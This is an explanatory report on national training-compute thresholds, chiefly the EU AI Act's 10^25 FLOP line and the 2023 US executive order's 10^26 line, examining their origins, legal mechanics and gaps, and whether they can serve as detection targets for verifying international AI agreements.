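# National training-compute thresholds as detection targets in international AI agreements

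## What a training-compute threshold measures and what it can be used for

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies to the training of an AI model. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text or other data through chips, which gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each adjustment takes a predictable number of operations, so a developer can calculate the total and compare it with the threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set one at 10^26. Both were designed to make companies report their own models to a government. Proposals for international AI agreements have since used these or similar numbers as limits that states would accept for themselves and inspectors would have to check. Whether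 a threshold written for company reporting can also serve as a limit on states depends on what it measures and on who has to act when a training run crosses it.

### Operations, speed and chips

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and twice as many in two weeks. A rule written in FLOP therefore applies to a particular training run, while a rule written in FLOP/s applies to anyone who owns a fast enough computer, whatever they do with it.

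To get from one to the other takes four quantities. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the AI Act, multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach in practice. Someone who starts from the total and wants the number of chips turns the formula round:

N = F / (p × u × t)

Here N is the number of chips, F the total in FLOP, p the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, u the share of peak achieved and t the time in seconds. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, for which the Commission takes a peak of 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s. At full speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 10^10 chip-seconds, or 117,000 H100-days. That is about 320 years on one chip or 100 days on 1,170 chips.

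No cluster runs at full speed for long, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the share of full speed achieved for language models between 20% and 60%. The study shares an author and a short title with Heim and Koessler's paper. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%. At 35%, near the middle of the study's range, the 10^25 run needs about 334,000 H100-days, nearly three times the full-speed figure.

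Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B suggests that 35% is about right. Erben and colleagues report that the run used 16,384 H100s, and they put its training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. With u at 35%, the formula gives a run of 82 days, which is within the two to four months they give as usual for recent large models.

Since clusters contain different chips, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, so the 25,000 A100s on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 are roughly 7,900 H100-equivalents.

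The conversion depends on numerical precision, because halving the number of bits a chip uses for each number typically doubles its peak operations per second. The 9.9 × 10^14 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and a developer who trains in 8-bit gets about twice as many FLOP from the same chips. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision, so the same cluster running for the same number of days can produce totals that differ by about a factor of two.

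### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would prefer to measure how dangerous a model is, but no one can yet do that reliably, especially before the model exists. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, whereas it can run capability tests only once there is a model to test. For many language models, the total compute is close to 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments on which the model trains). The developer settles both before the run begins because it has to reserve the chips and find the money.

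Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and their estimate implies that chips run at around 70% of peak performance. At 35%, the 10^25 run costs about $14 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Either way, the cost is small for a government, so a threshold high enough to exclude start-ups would exclude few states on cost alone.

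The link with capability is looser. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler trace this chain from compute to loss, capability and risk, and conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk because every link is imperfect. They still defend using it because every measure closer to risk is harder to take, easier to game or available only once the model is finished. They therefore recommend a threshold as an initial filter that is easy to apply and picks out models for closer examination.

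They advised counting only pre-training, the long first run on bulk data, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They acknowledged that these later improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues put the later stages at around 20% of the compute budget for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Some of the gain in capability now comes from inference, the computing that a model does while it answers a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the existing thresholds address it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model.

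What belongs in F is also disputed. The Commission wants developers to count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), but not failed experiments or safety testing. Heim and Koessler would stop counting at the end of pre-training. A company can follow whichever rule its regulator publishes, but two states that sign a treaty specifying only "10^25 FLOP" could each comply with their own reading of it and permit different models.

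### Four uses of one number

The most modest use of a threshold is to trigger a report. A developer whose training run will exceed it notifies an authority, which may then ask questions. The EU and US rules both work this way, although the EU adds duties such as risk assessment for models above the threshold. The regulator relies on the developer's own calculation of its compute, and the developer usually has little reason to hide a run that it plans to sell as a product.

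A government can also require supervision or a licence for any training run above the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a regime, in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. An authority then has to decide whether to allow a run before it starts, and it needs a way to stop a developer who does not wait for the decision.

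A threshold can also mark the start of a ban. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for controlling AI by treaty or verifying such controls, four of which give figures. The bans begin at 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the remaining two. The 10^25 ban is their reading of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), whose passage on thresholds describes 10^25 as an "initial ceiling" that would "trigger higher scrutiny" once crossed. A ceiling and a trigger for scrutiny are very different rules, and a reader can't tell from the figure alone which one is meant.

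The remaining use of a threshold is as a detection target, the size of violation that inspectors try to find, ideally with a stated probability of finding it and a deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten count a search for hidden computing capacity as successful only when no facility above the threshold remains unknown, so their detection target is the same as the legal threshold. A treaty could set the two separately. Its parties could ban training above 10^25 FLOP and design inspections to catch runs of 10^26, accepting that smaller violations may go undetected. But they would need separate reasons for their choice of detection target, and copying a figure from a reporting law would not supply those reasons.

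For each use of a threshold, one has to ask who must act on it and what happens if it is wrong. It can be too low and cover harmless models, or too high and miss dangerous ones. A fixed threshold can also become wrong over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

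### A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the run needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If H100s run at 35% of their peak speed, that is about a million H100-days, so the company reserves 10,000 H100s for 100 days.

The developer uses the number for planning and paperwork. The Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins and tolerates an error of 30%. In this case the true total lies between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25, which is above the EU line and well below the old American one, so the error makes no difference. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the EU line, gives its figure to two significant digits, and may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If 10^25 is too low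 a line, the company does some unnecessary compliance work and has a strong incentive to say so. If it is too high, the Commission can still designate a model below the line on other grounds. Either mistake is fairly minor, and someone is in a position to notice it.

A licensing body has to rule on a forecast of training compute. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically becomes sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before pre-training starts, which is enough notice for a report but very little for a safety review. Delaying the run for a longer review is expensive, since 10,000 idle H100s cost over $400,000 a day at Heim and Koessler's price. The body also has to monitor the run after approving it, because actual compute can exceed the forecast. If the chips reach 45% of peak performance instead of 35%, the same cluster produces almost 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 100 days.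 A threshold set too low makes developers wait for permission to do harmless work, while one set too high lets a dangerous model be trained before anyone has reviewed it, when refusing a licence can no longer prevent the training. Developers can also deliberately stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capability from below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

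Suppose that a government trains the same model in secret, in breach of a treaty. An inspector receives no estimate and no application. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that current laws rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to establish that every relevant run has been identified. Erben and colleagues therefore separate checking declared runs from finding undeclared ones. An authority can check a declared run by comparing the chip records with the 6 × P × D estimate. To find an undeclared run, it needs other sources, such as cloud companies' knowledge of their customers, registers of large clusters, or whistleblowers. Those sources may work tolerably well against a company, but a government hiding its own programme controls most of them.

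An inspector cannot look for 3 × 10^25 FLOP directly, because an operation leaves nothing to see once the chip has performed it. An inspector might find a building, a power supply or a shipment of chips, but how these relate to the treaty's threshold depends on quantities the violator chooses, such as the length of the run and the numerical precision. At 35% of peak performance, the run takes 10,000 H100s for 100 days or about 2,700 for a year, and 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve either number of chips. Smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of a verification regime to fail as thresholds come down.

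If a national threshold is wrong for use as a detection target, no one will object, because inspectors will find nothing, just as they would if the government had complied with the agreement. If the threshold is too low, inspectors are responsible for finding facilities they have no means of finding, while the other parties take comfort from their reports. If it is too high, a run that matters falls below the size inspectors are looking for.

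## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold

The 10^25 FLOP threshold entered the AI Act in the last days of negotiation, replacing a draft figure of 10^26. The drafts show when the number changed more clearly than why, and officials' current explanations for it date from after the deal.

### How the number entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use. It banned some uses, put strict duties on those it classed as high-risk, and asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that built products on them. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on all developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from shortly after negotiators agreed on the Act, the idea of sorting models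 by training compute came up late in the talks, and negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

By November 2023, EU governments disagreed over whether to regulate foundation models at all. *AI Act at risk* (November 2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that Germany, France and Italy backed self-regulation under pressure from their own AI companies. The Commission then offered a weaker text that kept stricter rules for more powerful models. According to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*, Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct but also wanted binding rules for models that posed systemic risks. Both approaches therefore required a way to identify the models that would face stricter rules.

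On 28 November 2023, Spain, which held the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a compromise text. This text, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), presumed that a model had "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A second trigger covered models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Eight days later, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) lowered the threshold to 10^25, specified that the compute was cumulative and dropped business users as a separate trigger. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, instead lists business users among the criteria in a new annex. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

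The Presidency's covering note describes its two thresholds as an initial classification, which the Commission would update as the market and the technology changed. It gives no reason for choosing 10^26. A widely read paper of July 2023 had offered 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the US order of October 2023 used the same figure, so the Presidency may have taken it from either. An obvious possible motive for the cut to 10^25 is that a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered any known model. Heim and Koessler found that even by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. This motive is an inference from the dates and the models, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

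Very few models exceeded 10^25 at the time. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought the threshold too high for that reason, writing the day after the deal that he knew only of GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others. The news site Verdict reported experts' claims that GPT-4 was the only one. At a press briefing the following Monday, the Commission called the figure a starting value that it could update and would later combine with other benchmarks, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, covering the same briefing, complained that it was still completely unclear whom the strictest rules were for.

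Seven months later, Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported training compute above the threshold. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it, so the public mostly had to rely on estimates even for the few models the threshold was meant to single out.

The European Commission published the fullest official explanation of the threshold a year after the deal, in a set of questions and answers titled *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission writes that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which agrees with the text of the Act, and that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros. The cost figure rests on an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024, so it can't have been the negotiators' evidence in December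 2023, although they may have had similar figures in mind. Heim and Koessler divide models into those above, at and below the frontier, which they place at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024. They read the EU as having chosen to cover models at the frontier and above.

No one in this record argues that 10^25 FLOP is the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

### From the presumption to the duties

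Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and cyberattack. A free and open-source licence exempts smaller models from some paperwork, but not models in this class.

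Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin before training does. This is because developers allocate their chips in advance, according to Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking its compute for as long as the model is in use, because further training may take the total over the threshold. If a developer crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission may classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

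The developer can also contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission will accept its case only if the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and training compute far above 10^25 FLOP makes that harder. Safety measures don't count as an argument, because the classification depends on what the model can do. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with the Digital Markets Act's procedure for large platforms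 disputing their gatekeeper status, and suggests that legislators included it because they knew so little about systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the model's reach among business users. A developer may ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. For a model near the threshold, training compute therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission must act first, but the Commission can still override the resulting classification.

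### The power to change the number

Legislators expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date. Article 51(3), as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it change technical details of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97, the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. The Presidency's November draft had provided for implementing acts, which the Presidency preferred because they give member states more say. In its note to the other governments, it said it expected to have to give way to Parliament on some of these powers.

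The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to revisit the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But more efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, and raising the threshold would keep it from capturing smaller companies as a result. Heim and Koessler think the Act supports raising it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no date. They argue that if legislators had meant the models of 2023, they would have said so for legal certainty. The Commission agrees in its guidelines that the standard isn't a fixed level of capability.

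The Commission had still not changed the threshold by July 2025, when the guidelines twice noted that there was no delegated act. Its web page for Article 51 gives the original figure, which suggests that nothing had changed by late 2026 either. That is weaker evidence, since a web page can lag behind the Official Journal, where the EU publishes such acts.

### What goes into the total

Recital 111 lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation alongside pre-training, so their compute counts towards the total. From this the European Commission derives a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of existing ones, it counts the compute used to train them.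 It may leave out the compute for synthetic data that anyone can download and for auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, it may also leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

The exemption for parent models can leave a large amount of compute out of a developer's total. Suppose a second company uses the 400-billion-parameter model of the earlier example, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, to write five trillion tokens of private text. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Writing the text therefore takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on it takes another 2.1 × 10^24. The company's total is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold even though the small model learned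 from one well above it.

The Commission uses a relative test for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the Act's term for the party that carries the duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the test is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company would become its provider only by using more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is above the 10^25 threshold for a new model. The Commission says that few modifications now meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking.

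The one-third test also leaves a gap when two companies train a model in turn. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute. On a literal reading, neither company has to notify the Commission. The Commission describes the test as indicative and could still designate the model if it learned of it. A treaty that adopted the same rules would have the same gap, and a state might look for it.

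The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models that do one narrow task are excluded regardless of their compute, and the Commission's examples include weather forecasting and chess. A treaty that adopted the threshold without the definition would also cover narrow models trained above it.

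### Who is covered, and what enforcement rests on

The duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. This includes offering it as a download, through a paid interface or as a chatbot on a website. The rules apply wherever the company is based, and RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* stresses that they reach US companies that want to operate in the EU. If a developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, the duties fall instead on any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there.

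The threshold also does not cover models that developers use only for research before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Purely internal use can count as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A laboratory could therefore train a model with 10^26 FLOP and keep it for its own experiments without having any obligations to the Commission.

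The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Under the timetable in its guidelines, it has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the models that were already above 10^25 when negotiators chose that threshold have the longest grace period.

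Most of the information the Commission can act on comes from the companies. They estimate their own compute, and many will demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, in which case the Commission focuses on whether they keep to it. Companies that don't sign the code have to explain what they do instead and can expect more requests for information. Firms that build on a model may complain about its developer, and the scientific panel may raise an alert. None of these is a way to search for unannounced models.

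### The exclusion of military and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. It also preserves the member states' powers over national security. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states and that public international law is the better framework for military AI. If someone later uses an excluded system for civilian purposes, the Act applies.

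The exemption covers AI systems, the products built around models, but the 10^25 threshold applies to the models themselves. A contractor that sold a bare model to an army might therefore have to argue that the sale is also exempt on national security grounds. A government that trains a model for its own forces does not have this problem, because a ministry that keeps its model to itself does not supply it to a market, even though the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

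A company in a member state that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and secure it. If that state's defence ministry trains an identical model on identical chips for its intelligence service, it has none of these duties and may keep the run secret. The EU's legislators therefore never had to decide how large a secret government run must be to matter, or how anyone would detect it. A treaty that sets its limit on states at 10^25 FLOP takes the number from a law that doesn't cover secret government runs, which are the ones the treaty most needs to detect.

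## The 2023 US executive order's 10^26 threshold

The American threshold was ten times the European one, and no known model crossed it while it was in force. President Joe Biden set it in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, about five weeks before the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers that Congress has already granted, so the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump did so in January 2025, but by then other American rules and bills already used the same number.

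### Reports to the Department of Commerce

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (its parameters), how they protected both from attack, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. They did not need permission to train, and the order did not require them to run the tests. Heim and Koessler expected companies to run them anyway, because a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

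A company can't apply that definition with certainty before training, so the order set interim thresholds. Until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Without the word "integer", a developer who trained partly in integer arithmetic could leave those operations out. Heim and Koessler advised the EU, whose AI Act counts only floating-point operations, to adopt the wider term. Commerce was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence on its conditions, then update them regularly.

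For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the interim figure was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. With H100s at 35% of peak, such a run takes about 3,300 H100-days, or 33 chips for 100 days. Those chips fit in five standard AI servers, so inspectors would have almost no chance of finding a secret run near this threshold by looking for the building. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model that outside estimates put above it. They were unsure whether a compute threshold suits biology, because researchers have done little work on scaling laws there and data quality matters more. Specialised biological tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, which brings many more developers into scope.

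The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. These include the power to demand information from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. Commerce later justified the reports on the same grounds in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It wanted to know how many companies were developing such models so that it could judge whether to stimulate development. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether adversaries could disable or misuse them. A government that collects reports partly to encourage the development of more large models uses the threshold differently from one that has promised other states to stay below it.

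The same Act makes the reports confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. So a foreign government would normally have learned nothing from the reports, even if every American company had reported perfectly.

### The figure for computing clusters

The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything on it. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre that were connected, directly or through one another, by network links of over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The networking condition distinguishes a training cluster from unrelated servers in the same building, because chips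 that train one model together have to exchange results constantly.

A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many in 8-bit, and the order did not specify a precision. Either number was very large for 2023. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, which had about a sixth of the required speed at 16-bit.

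The two interim figures are poorly matched. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 35% of peak, would finish a 10^26 run in 33 days. But a developer who can wait 100 days needs only about 33,000 H100s for the same run, and one who can wait a year needs about 9,200. Both of these clusters are well below the threshold. The cluster reports would have shown the government who could train very large models quickly, but would have missed many of the places where someone could train them slowly. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first posted in 2023 and later revised, proposes the same 10^20 FLOP/s as a limit on how fast anyone may run a finished model.

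### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The order applied the 10^26 threshold to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which these companies would report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The legal basis was the president's emergency powers over international commerce, together with a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information about their own customers.

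This provision comes closest in the order to what an inspector needs, because the chips' owner supplies the information and the developer has no say in it. Heim and Koessler count this among the advantages of compute as a measure, since a cloud company can check how much compute its customers use without seeing their data or model designs. But the provision covers only those who rent from American companies or their resellers, and a government hiding a training run would have good reason to use its own chips.

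The interim test was also narrower than the one for American developers, because a run had to both use more than 10^26 operations and take place on a single-site cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s with the fast network links. A foreign customer who rented 50,000 H100s could have finished a 10^26 run in 67 days without triggering a report.

### Why 10^26

The order does not explain the figure. A senior administration official told reporters that, as the official understood it, the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was aimed at the next generation of models. The trade publication CIO Dive reported the remark in an article that mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second.

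Outside estimates support the official's claim. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an early commentary on the order, cites a rumour of about 2 × 10^25. If the estimates are right, training GPT-4, the best-known large model in October 2023, took less than a quarter of the compute needed to trigger a report.

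*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the earlier paper that used 10^26 as an example, shows how one could arrive at such a number, although nothing in the order ties the figure to the paper. Its appendix on legal definitions makes no definite recommendation and notes that no broadly capable model had yet appeared dangerous enough to need such rules. The appendix mentions 10^26 once as an example of a level above which any foundation model might be presumed capable of danger, and again as a possible exemption level, so that small and academic developers below it would know that the rules did not apply to them. It estimates that the compute for such a run would cost nearly $100 million or more.

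The argument for 10^26 rests on the models that already existed. If none of them is dangerous, a regulator can exempt models up to their size and look closely at larger ones. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a regulator who chose 10^26 in 2024 should have done so because it believed that no model at the time had worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. That is a defensible reason to exempt existing models, but it does little to establish how large a secret training run must be to pose a threat.

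*Frontier AI Regulation* also points out two ways its example threshold would weaken. As algorithms improve, models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous, so it suggests a formula that would lower the threshold automatically. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further, so it suggests some minimal requirements for open models one or two orders of magnitude lower, which for a 10^26 threshold means 10^25 or 10^24. The order used neither idea, though it did tell Commerce to keep the conditions up to date.

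Understanding AI and *Data-Centric AI Governance* both call the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. *Data-Centric AI Governance* adds that some of the largest existing models were already capable of helping with harmful activities, yet all of them fell below the threshold. If that is right, the threshold was already too high when Biden signed the order, regardless of whether compute is a good measure.

### The reporting rule Commerce proposed

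Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the reporting threshold for clusters, they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row.

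This schedule is better suited to an industrial survey than to supervision. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s filed its April report and decided a few days later to do a training run of 10^26 operations. At 35% of peak performance, the run would finish before the end of May, but Commerce would not hear of it until 15 July. This would probably be rare, since companies usually plan such runs well ahead.

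Commerce's proposal, issued nearly a year after the order, kept the 10^26 threshold. The only numerical condition it proposed changing was the networking speed, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, and left biological models above 10^23 for a separate survey.

The draft clarified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition, the step that makes up most of training, would count as two operations, since counting it as one would halve the total. When measuring a cluster's speed, companies would have to leave out the higher figures that chipmakers quote for calculations that skip zeros. The draft defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run" and didn't say whether a developer should add together several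 runs on the same model. The EU's text settles this by counting cumulative compute. Companies could have asked the bureau what it meant, but in a treaty the same gap would become a dispute between governments, each able to claim that it had followed the wording.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and wrote that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Because the range included zero, the public still could not tell whether any company exceeded either threshold, eight months after Commerce sent out a compulsory survey. Commerce expected the rule to take all companies together 5,000 hours of work a year. Some still objected, including Omaar (2024), whose *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, criticized the use of computing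 thresholds.

### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised its rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The interim numbers had not been replaced, and the duty to replace them lapsed with the order.

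Models began to cross the 10^26 threshold in early 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) reported no known models above it. By April, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimates put two publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. The same study projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. If that projection holds, the US threshold, which covered no models when Biden set it, will by then cover more models than the EU's 10^25 threshold did in early 2025.

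The federal government has since turned to a different kind of test. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as aiming to speed up AI innovation and improve security. According to Defense One (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, after which the National Security Agency would decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls this a notable departure for an administration that had otherwise favoured deregulation. But Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. Other governments also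 can't apply the test themselves, because the United States keeps the benchmarks secret.

### Export controls and state laws

In its last week, the Biden administration adopted the 10^26 threshold in export controls. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion classed models above it as "controlled models" and restricted exports of their weights unless the weights were already public, because anyone who has the weights can run a model without paying to train it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes the framework's aim as keeping the United States and its allies in the lead. The restrictions were meant to stop the most advanced American models from reaching China and other rivals, including through data centres in third countries. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, days before companies had to comply.

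This was the second American attempt, after the cloud provision of 2023, to apply the 10^26 threshold across borders. Here the threshold identified the finished models that the United States wanted to keep from its rivals. It did not limit what those rivals could train themselves, and an exporter could apply it using its own training records, without any inspection abroad.

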